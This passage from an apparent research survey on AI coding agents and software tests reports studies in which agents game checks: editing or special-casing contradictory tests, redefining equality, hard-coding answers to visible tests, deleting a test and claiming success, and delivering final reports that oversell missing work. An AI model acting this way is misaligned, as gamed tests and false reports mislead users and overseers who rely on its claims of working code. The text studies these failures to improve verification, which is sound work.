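According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that tests generated from incorrect code were less often correct, covered less of the program and caught fewer bugs. But Huang and colleagues counted every test that passed on the buggy program as a sign that the bug had misled the model, and some of those tests were correct. For example, a test that `total(50)` is 50 is correct, and it also passes on the faulty discount function. In Zhao and colleagues' data, over 90% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so the 2024 measure greatly overstated the effect.

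Warning the model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected several programs of known quality for each task and measured how well a model's tests ranked them. Every model they tried did significantly worse when the prompt included a possibly incorrect solution. The models tended to follow that solution even though they were told it might be wrong.

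Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They had 11 models write tests for 318 buggy functions from 17 projects, and ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In some conditions, the model first wrote a short description of what the function was supposed to do. They then either left the code in the prompt beside this description or removed it.

| What the model had when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Functions with at least one effective test (of 318) |
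|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to analyse it for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |
| Buggy code and a description drawn from it | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Description only, written after analysing the code for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

The percentages are small because most tests behave the same on both versions of a function. The last column is easier to interpret and gives the share of functions in which the models exposed the bug, which was about 14% with the buggy code in view and 23% or 27% with only a description. The experiment differs from Konstantinou and colleagues' in language, tasks and design, but the size of the effect is similar.

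Asking a model to look for bugs helped only when the code was then removed. If the code stayed, the instruction did not change the share of misguided tests. Models that had neither the code nor a description, only surrounding details such as the function's name and parameters, still exposed bugs in more functions than models that had the buggy code. They largely guessed, and 43% of their tests passed on neither the buggy nor the correct version.

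In another condition, the models were shown the fixed code, and 8.51% of the tests they wrote were effective and only 0.46% were misguided. Nobody has the fixed code when looking for a bug, so these figures are an upper bound on what to expect in practice.

A description that a model derives from buggy code can contain the bug. Zhao and colleagues had people inspect 318 descriptions from each of two models. The bug survived in 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's, and these accounted for more than half of the functions with misguided tests. But 62% of Gemini's descriptions and 47% of Qwen's stated the correct behaviour, even though the code did something else. A model can infer the correct behaviour when a function's name and surroundings reveal its purpose, or when the mistake is familiar, such as failing to escape text before inserting it into a web page. It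 could not infer the shop's rule about orders of exactly 100 euros from a function called `total`.

These data suggest that more capable models are still prone to follow a bug instead of noticing it. The models that wrote the largest share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.72), and models with extended reasoning wrote more misguided tests than those without, 4.61% against 2.94%. A model that reads code accurately will also read its bugs accurately. All 11 models are older than the current generation, so the results don't prove that today's best models behave the same way, but they give no reason to expect the problem to fade with ability alone.

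### Errors that survive when the tester is blind

Writing tests without seeing the code prevents an author from copying from it, but doesn't help if the author misunderstood the requirement, because the same author will probably misunderstand it again when writing the tests.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents on sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. They judged the work with the project developers' tests, which were *held-out tests*, meaning the agent never sees them. In a side experiment, four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran these suites on the developers' correct program and, if the same model had written a wrong program for that request, on that program too.

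| Model | Accepted the correct program | Rejected wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

A useful suite accepts correct programs much more often than wrong ones. Fable 5's suites accepted 56% of the correct programs and 87% of its own wrong ones, so on these figures a pass would be slight evidence against a program. GPT-5.6's suites showed the same pattern, at 30% and 49%. Kimi K3's suites accepted correct and wrong programs at nearly the same rate. Only with GLM-5.2's suites, at 42% and about 17%, was a pass meaningful evidence that a program was correct.

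These comparisons are rough because wrong programs were available in only 7 to 20 projects per model. Fable 5's rejection rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. Those projects may also have had harder requests than the rest. The acceptance rates are more reliable because they are based on much more data, with margins of about seven or eight points either way. Blind suites from four capable models rejected a correct program about half the time or more.

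A program fails a test suite if it fails any one test, so a single wrong test is enough to make a correct program fail. If each of ten tests independently has a 7% chance of being wrong, a correct program passes all ten only 48% of the time. When it fails, the agent may change the program instead of the wrong test.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to reject good work on a wider range of tasks. They asked 19 models to write a *verifier*, a program that decides whether any proposed solution to a task is acceptable, without seeing any of the solutions it would judge. On 222 tasks, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The high rejection rates overstate how well the verifiers worked, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects 100% of invalid solutions.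 In the records analysed for this problem, verifiers that rejected everything produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections.

The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but they often tested them on solutions built from the same assumptions. In one task, an agent had to process a customer's credit card application. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that listed the permitted operations but omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed. The sample solution it wrote to test the verifier also omitted the lookup, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. The test itself failed because the agent had used up its budget for running code, but the agent submitted the verifier anyway. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions the researchers had prepared.

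More reasoning made little difference. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its overall score out of 100 rose by 0.5 points in one agent framework and fell by 1.3 in another.

Shared misreadings are easier to see in scientific programming, because someone can inspect the calculations behind the expected answers. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers examined all 249 incorrect submissions. In 71 (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

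One of these came from Kimi K3, whose task was to compute the stress in a material that hardens as it deforms. The agent misinterpreted one of the material's parameters, then calculated its tests' expected results from the same misinterpretation. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. Hiding the program from the tester would not have helped if the tester had misinterpreted the parameter in the same way.

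The 28.5% is a share of the failures, so it doesn't show how often agents make such errors in general. Language models assigned the labels, and the three initial judges gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases; a fourth model settled the rest. These agents could also see their own code, so the figure counts copied errors and misreadings together. A submission could have several labels, and some weaknesses were more common than a shared error. The tests left out relevant conditions in 73% of the failures, and in 70% the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also have. In another 30 cases, the agent found a discrepancy and adjusted the test or explained the result away. In one task, for instance, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its faulty program.

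### Where independence can come from

Having a different author write the tests does not fully prevent shared misreadings, because different authors make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 independently written programs from their 1986 experiment on a million random inputs. Most failures affected only one program, so a second author would still help. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Because some inputs are hard for almost everyone, the covariance in Ghanem's formula can be well above zero even when the builder and tester are different people who have never met.

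The easiest way to gain some independence is to write the tests in a fresh context, which takes only a new session. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, this raised fault detection from about 14% to 25%. A fresh context removes the influence of the code and of any reasoning that led to it, but the model still has the same habits of reading a requirement. The blind suites in Cuadron and Gupta's study were weak, as one would expect if those habits matter.

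Using another model changes the habits, at least in part. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished programs, half of them correct and half wrong, without knowing who had written them. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs but only 37–52% of those by other models. They also rejected more of the other models' correct programs, 45–61% compared with 14–34% of their own. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from being stricter with other models' code, and the reviewers were only a few points better at telling right from wrong. Even the best of the ten reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted the correct one in only 19% of matched pairs. All ten had the program in front of them, which may have made them less accurate.

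Hamdi and colleagues had one model write the program and a second model test it without being able to read the source code. The tester wrote tests from the specification, ran them on a compiled copy of the program, and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions (93%) were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 of 85 (88%) were correct. Working alone and in a single attempt, Astra had scored 82% and Fable 87%.

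In one of the reversed runs, Fable's first program for an elasticity problem agreed with an exact solution to about eleven decimal places, but that solution covered only a simple, uniform deformation. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes and found failures, and Fable corrected one part of the calculation. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's own checks.

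This experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from having a second model. The pairs could run and revise their code, while models making a single attempt could not. That ability raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 33% to 66% without a separate tester. A fair comparison would give one model both roles, in separate sessions and with the same budget, but Hamdi and colleagues didn't run one. They describe their result as exploratory.

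A reference program can supply expected answers, but it adds independence only if it has a different origin from the program under test. When an agent writes its own reference, the two programs can share errors, as with the 71 shared errors in the finite element study. A working system is a better source. In one VerifierBench task, an agent had to exchange a customer's purchase. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code framework, carried out the exchange in the test environment and recorded the resulting state, and its verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. In another framework, the same model relied on an expected exchange that it had never managed to run, and its verifier accepted none of them. Where no reference exists, checking a known property can partly substitute for one, as with the shifted boundary, but a program can satisfy many such properties and still be wrong.

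People can bring in information that the agent does not have. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, agents working alone completed 51% of the 20-request sequences on average. The figure rose to 59% when, after each request that failed the developers' held-out tests, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Starting a fresh conversation on the same broken code without this message did not help agents find the mistakes they had already missed.

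The person who owns a requirement can also settle questions that independent readings of it can't. If two models and a reference program all apply a discount only above 100 euros, the shop's owner can still say that it starts at 100. But that authority doesn't make the checks people write reliable. Yin and colleagues audited the verifiers supplied with the published benchmarks they used, and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those, the benchmark's software for reading test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

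## Locking the checks or letting them be revised

Neither people nor models reliably write correct checks, so someone has to decide what happens when a program fails one. As the discount example showed, an agent can weaken a test it is allowed to edit. A *frozen* test, which the solver cannot change once it has started on the solution, prevents this, but any mistakes in the test also stay. Those mistakes can lead the solver to break correct code. For example, if the function correctly uses `>=` but the test expects `total(100)` to be 100, the easiest way to pass is to put the bug back.

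### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents tasks that no agent can pass without breaking the specification. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real Python projects from SWE-bench. The "one-off" tasks have one wrong expected value, while the "conflicting" tasks expect both the right value and a wrong one for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test suite on the project's real fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped the suite if either passed.

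The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to modify them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still passed the tests in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. The agents cheated much less on the shorter contest problems, with GPT-5 doing so on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

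On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input, and redefined equality comparisons. In one Django task, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that compares as equal to any text.

Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, which groups together two different outcomes. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a planted false assertion and added a comment explaining why. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but the new assertion was correct. An agent can also pass by adding a special case to satisfy the false assertion, which obeys the instruction but leaves a bug in the program.

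Making the tests read-only stops agents from editing them, but agents can still write special cases for the tests or redefine comparisons. This restriction worked well on Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, and agents still did well on the original, unaltered tasks. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents did worse on the original tasks.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. In the main experiment, agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and kept receiving reports of failed tests. With the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Opus 4.1.

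Newer models vary even more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, but also said that a solution had to pass every test to be accepted. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test. Locking the file would prevent only the editing. In 120 runs each, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

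These three models noted the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect. But when Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, there was no cheating in 280 runs with seven models.

In ImpossibleBench, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. Much of the cheating may therefore have been a guess about which of two conflicting instructions mattered more, though that doesn't excuse the failure to mention the conflict. A strict prompt may also be less effective on larger projects. On SWE-bench, the cheating rate was 54% with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one.

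### Locks in ordinary work

Most real tasks contain no planted contradiction, so rates like these would be surprising in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real coding sessions that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, collected from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own work. A language model used a rubric to check each session for overselling (claiming more success than the agent had achieved) and monitor evasion (weakening review or oversight without permission). It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences.

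In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions had severe overselling and 1.9% had severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. These figures don't measure how often agents weaken tests, because both categories also include many other behaviours, such as merging code without authorisation, and the figures exclude milder cases.

One of the sessions shows why a simple lock isn't always possible. A user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests. The agent failed to convert one of them, deleted it, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and said it had converted the integration tests. A read-only test file would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have prevented the update the user asked for.

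A lock can instead apply to one piece of work at a time. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework in which a person approves a specification and a list of tests before coding starts. Consort then stores a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. An ordinary program with no language model selects the next step. One agent handles the tests and another writes the code. If the coding agent tries to delete or weaken a test, Consort flags the attempt. Consort records success only when the test runner reports a pass on a fresh copy of a real database, regardless of what the agent claims.

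Consort allows a locked test to change only when a later feature legitimately replaces behaviour that the test requires, as when the shop decides to start its discount at 150 euros. A designated step then changes only the tests that the new feature supersedes, under an explicit rule, and Consort runs the verification again. An ordinary failing test stays locked, and the coding agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code before the case goes to a person.

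The exception covers tests that have gone out of date, but not tests that were wrong from the start. Under these rules, an agent facing a faulty test would first try to repair code that needs no repair, and might well satisfy the test before a person saw it. Hartman, who built Consort, presents its effect on code quality as a hypothesis for a future experiment, so the argument for it currently rests on its design.

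### When the agent can revise its own tests

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for revision. Its first experiment tested whether writing tests helps a model think, even if nobody runs them. Each model had to give an overview of the problem, write three to five tests with the expected answers worked out step by step, choose an algorithm, and then write the program. GPT-5 mini solved 70.0% of 224 LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 67.9% and Qwen3-Coder-30B 44.9%. Without the test-writing step, and with the rest of the prompt unchanged, the rates were 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points lower.

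Those are small gains, and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Most of the prompt's benefit came from its other steps. GPT-5 mini solved 53.1% when it just wrote a program, and 68.4% with every step except the tests.

The main experiment used RepoEval, a set of 455 functions removed from eight Python projects for an agent to rewrite. TDD-Agent explores the project, writes tests, writes the function and runs the tests. It can then change the function, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. A function counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which are held out from the agent. The table gives the percentage of correct functions for the full agent and four reduced versions of it.

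| What the agent does | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function once, without tests | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Writes the function and revises it by reflection, without tests | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Writes tests, then the function, with no revision | 69.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Writes tests, freezes them, then revises only the function | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
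| Writes tests, then revises both | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

Letting the models revise the tests added 8.1 points for GPT-5 mini, 11.2 for DeepSeek and 2.0 for Qwen. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek did better with no tests than with frozen ones, as long as they could reconsider their code. DeepSeek also did better in mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent with no fixed test-first procedure, where it got 84.2% right. Yu and colleagues think that errors and gaps in the initial tests limited the frozen version, since an agent that has to satisfy a wrong test gets wrong feedback in every round.

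The two agents differed in more than permission to edit tests, however. The agent with frozen tests could not add tests either, although adding a test doesn't weaken the existing ones. After a failure, the full agent was prompted to consider whether the code or the tests were at fault, while the frozen version was prompted to consider only what was wrong with the code. After a pass, only the full agent had to consider whether its tests were thorough enough. Some of the gain may come from these extra questions or from the added tests, and a lock that allowed additions might keep some of it.

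The frozen tests were also the agent's own unreviewed first attempt. The result is a good reason not to freeze an agent's first draft of its tests, but much weaker evidence against freezing tests that someone else has written from the requirement and checked.

The revisions improved the tests. After each round, Yu and colleagues ran the agent's test suites on the correct function and on 20 deliberately damaged copies of it. Over the rounds, the correct function passed more of the suites, and the suites caught more of the damaged copies. Most of the improvement in the agent's code came in the first six or seven rounds.

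The researchers also looked for the harm expected from editable tests, where an agent discards a valid test to save faulty code or breaks correct code to satisfy a wrong test. They found this in 3.0% of failures with GPT-5 mini (3 of 99), 4.8% with DeepSeek (2 of 42) and 8.1% with Qwen (15 of 185). The agents therefore rarely abused their ability to edit tests in this experiment, but they had little reason to cheat, because they could stop whenever they liked and gained nothing from passing their own tests.

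### Failures that look like successes

Revision made the programs correct more often, but most of the full agent's remaining errors were *matched failures*, in which the function passes the agent's own tests and fails the held-out ones. Some of the tests in these cases were wrong and rejected even the correct function. Others were valid but too weak to expose the bug. Yu and colleagues describe how code and tests can change together until the code passes the tests, even though both miss something the project requires.

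The paper reports matched failures only for the full agent, which could revise its tests, so it is unclear whether revision made self-confirmation more or less common. With GPT-5 mini, 136 functions were wrong when the tests were frozen and 99 when the agent could revise them. More than half of the 99 were matched failures, which are hidden from the user because the wrong function passes the agent's own tests. If 100 of the 136 failures under frozen tests were matched, revision reduced the number of hidden errors. If only 40 were, revision increased it. For someone who relies on the agent's report, the number of hidden errors matters as much as the overall success rate.

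The evidence on revising rubrics has a similar gap. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave five models creative writing tasks and a rubric with a planted flaw, a line of code that gave the maximum score to any text containing a particular irrelevant word. Each model wrote a response, then a critique praising it according to the flawed rubric. It then rewrote the rubric while it could still see all of this material, and finally wrote a new response using only the task and the new rubric.

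The trap word appeared in 59% of first responses and 3.2% of final ones. Just telling the models not to exploit the rubric left it in about 42%. In a smaller test with two coding agents, the planted flaw was an instruction to end every text with a question, and the rate fell from 69% to zero. The writing did not score worse when another model graded it against the original rubric without the trap.

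These flaws were easy to recognise because they had nothing to do with the task. Gallego shows that a model can remove an obvious loophole after exploiting it. The experiment does not test whether the same model would leave a sound but inconvenient requirement alone, and no one else approved the new rubric. Both gaps matter more when rubrics change during training, because the model may then gain from a looser one.

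### Objecting without editing

An agent can be allowed to dispute a test without being allowed to change it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small Python services, with five runs of each. In their most thorough setup, a verifier in a fresh context wrote tests from the specification and froze them before it saw the program, then read the program and added more tests. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received descriptions of the failures but not the test code, and it could reject any complaint that contradicted the specification.

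Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, depending on the arrangement, were themselves wrong. Yet a rule that blocked the release of any program with a failing test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of the false failures occurred because the researchers' software ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder reported this fault and left its code unchanged. With those tests running properly, the rule would still have blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs.

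None of the builders broke a correct program in response to a bad test. This is encouraging because it means a mistake in a frozen test need not corrupt the code if the agent has another way to respond. But every program in the study was correct, so Sion and April could not observe whether a builder with a faulty program would use that option to excuse its bugs.

### Amending a locked test

These studies suggest a procedure for changing a test without simply letting the solver rewrite it. When the shop's faulty frozen test fails on the correct function, the agent leaves both as they are, stops and requests an amendment:

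```
Current test:   total(100) == 100
Proposed test:  total(100) == 90
Requirement:    "a 10% discount applies to orders of 100 euros or more"
Reason:         100 is included, and 10% off 100 is 90
Requested by:   coding agent
Approved by:    (pending)
```

The record keeps the old test and its result. Sion and April kept such a record for their own faulty software. They left the registered results unchanged, reported the corrected ones separately, and logged every departure from the plan. Without such a record, a later reader can't tell a correction from the kind of unreported change that many medical researchers made to their trial outcomes.

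The reason for changing a test has to come from the requirement. "The function returns 90" doesn't count, because an agent with the faulty function could also write "the function returns 100". As a rule of thumb, someone who has never seen the program should be able to follow the argument and reach the same number. If the requirement doesn't settle the question, the shop's owner has to clarify it before the test can change.

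Someone other than the solver then decides, because agents can produce plausible excuses for a result they already have. *why do models task game* describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to speed up chart software without changing its output. The model noted that the automated checks would not catch changes to the output, then met the time limit by changing most of it. It reasoned that the change "might be considered a feature, not a bug". This behaviour was rare (2 of 77 runs), but the post's experiments indicate that the model's beliefs about oversight affect whether it games a task.

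A second model may not judge such excuses well. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of it on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4 accepted "backward compatibility" as a reason for code that did the opposite of what the task required. The approver should therefore work out the expected answer from the requirement before reading the agent's proposal. This takes a few seconds for the discount but longer for a large project, which is one reason to ask for approval only when someone wants to change or remove a test, and to let the agent keep its additional tests in a separate file.

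After approval, the whole test suite runs again, including tests that passed before. As in the red step of test-driven development, the new test should also fail on a version of the function that uses `>`. The rerun may reveal other tests with the same mistake. For example, a test that expects a total of 105 euros for a 100-euro order plus 5 euros for delivery would also fail on the correct function and need its own amendment.

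None of these studies tests the four steps together. Because the procedure starts with a failing test, it can miss an error that the code and the test share. If the function contains `>` and the frozen test expects 100, the test passes and nobody requests an amendment. To find that mistake, someone has to compare passing tests, as well as failing ones, with the requirement.

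## Solutions fitted to a check that was fixed in advance

Even a frozen test suite without a single mistake can pass a wrong program. Suppose a tester who has never seen the shop's code reads the requirement, writes three tests and locks them. They expect orders of 50, 100 and 150 euros to cost 50, 90 and 135 euros, which is right. The agent reads the tests and writes:

```
def total(amount):
    known = {50: 50, 100: 90, 150: 135}
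    return known.get(amount, amount)
```

The function looks up the amount in a small table and returns any amount not listed there unchanged. All three tests pass, but a customer with a 200-euro order pays 200 euros instead of 180. A blind tester wrote the tests from the requirement before the function was written, and the agent could not edit them, but it could still fit the function to them.

Agents fit solutions to fixed checks in real work. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026), two coding agents wrote programs to identify which verses of the Quran someone had recited, using a speech-recognition transcript. The agents could not change the data or the scoring script. They could only edit their own program, run the score and keep whatever improved it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, finished its three runs with 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written into the code,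 largely memorised answers to individual recordings. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote in none. Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude's (0.007 against 0.078), so the memorising programs looked far better on the visible score alone.

### Visible scores and held-out scores

The usual way to detect this is to keep some tests back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks around that idea, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. A second set stays hidden until the end. The measure is

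gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and a third filters the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

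Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, regardless of their held-out scores. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size predicts the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21) and may not be the real cause. The longest tasks had on average nine times as much code as the shortest but almost the same number of visible tests (54 against 53). Each test therefore had to cover far more code, and the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of features.

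The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the program that scored higher on the visible tests.

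Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so some gap would probably appear even if the agent had never seen a test. A group of agents working from the specification alone would have shown how large that gap is, but the experiments compare only different sets of visible tests. A side study gives some idea. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines without using SpecBench. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs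 that it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a large public test suite of valid programs, which could not expose this failure.

More work on the program did not reliably close the gap. In the paper's earlier experiments on code for graphics processors, the gap between the shares of tasks with visible and real improvements grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100, as the bound for repeated attempts would suggest. Training a model against visible tests creates the same pressure. Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

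These agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026. Stronger models in the study had smaller gaps, but even the newest models still have them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra long engineering tasks and scored the results on both provided and hidden cases. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the models overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points. Some hidden cases deliberately differed from the provided ones, so overfitting cannot account for the whole gap.

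The provided cases were still useful. Selecting the attempt with the highest score on them from a set of eight gave about half the improvement that selecting by hidden score would have given.

### A perfect score and an unused library

Held-out tests would have missed the failure described in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), because the behaviour under test was correct. The Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table written in the web framework React, with sorting, row selection and resizable columns. The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, another framework, as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. The instructions ruled out a "monolithic demo", a single application with everything inside it.

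The check was a set of 222 browser tests. Agents with access could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The original React table passed all 222, so a correct copy would too. Because a browser can only test components that appear on a page, the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents wrote this demo themselves.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped this warning and some other guidance. They then examined four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

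| Model and condition | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Parts unused or missing in each run (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

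Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With them, scores were nearly perfect, but two of the six Claude runs and five of the six GPT runs put some of the required behaviour directly into the demo. The remaining GPT run, with 161 passes, never ran the tests it had been given. For 12 of the 20 affected parts, the library contained working code that the demo never called, and for the other eight it contained no working code.

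Ma and colleagues used a *no-op ablation* to confirm that the 12 parts were unused. They replaced the library function meant to do the work with one that did nothing, then ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests passed before and after the change, so the passes could not have come from the library. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use cut the passes from 29 to 17. Across all the parts tested, the change made no difference to the passes for the 12 unused parts but reduced them for the three used parts included for comparison.

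The agents' final messages did not reveal the problem. In one run, a GPT agent reported that it had implemented reusable table components with sorting, selection and resizing, and that all 222 tests passed, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library in it.

The researchers do not call this reward hacking because they reserve that term for exploiting a faulty or leaky measure. Here the tests were correct, the agents could not read them, and nobody had told the agents that passing was the goal. The label does fit the usual, broader definition, since the score was supposed to indicate a working library. The researchers leave open whether the agents knew they were taking a shortcut or failed to notice that the library was missing.

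Eighteen runs on one task cannot show how common this is. Claude left library parts unused or missing in two of three runs without the warning and none of three with it, so the warning may have helped, but these are too few runs to tell. The zeros in the no-tests rows are partly a result of the method. Those agents delivered no demo that the tests could use, so they had nowhere but the libraries to put the behaviour, and the researchers wrote demos that called the libraries. The scores of 148 to 189 are better evidence that the libraries contained real work.

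### What a model learns from a visible test

A visible test shows the right answer for one case, and the agent has to work out the general rule. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured how often models do this. They wrote descriptions that left a rule open, such as "remove duplicates from a list", and gave each model the same inputs with two different sets of expected outputs. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the expected output was 3, 1, 2 (original order) in one set and 1, 2, 3 (sorted order) in the other. The model wrote a separate program for each set, and succeeded only if each program followed the rule behind its set on 30 new inputs.

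There were 120 such pairs, covering 20 kinds of ambiguity, including the shop's problem of whether a threshold includes the value itself. When the description stated the rule in words, Qwen3.6-27B followed both versions of the rule in every pair. When only the tests conveyed the rule, it got both programs right in 60.6% of pairs (95% interval 43.1% to 76.7%). The newer Qwen3.8-27B did so in 65.8% of pairs, and three smaller models in between 11% and 24%. Most errors occurred when the tests required a rule other than the one the model usually assumed. Qwen3.6 followed the tests in 66.9% of those cases, compared with 92.5% when the tests matched its usual assumption.

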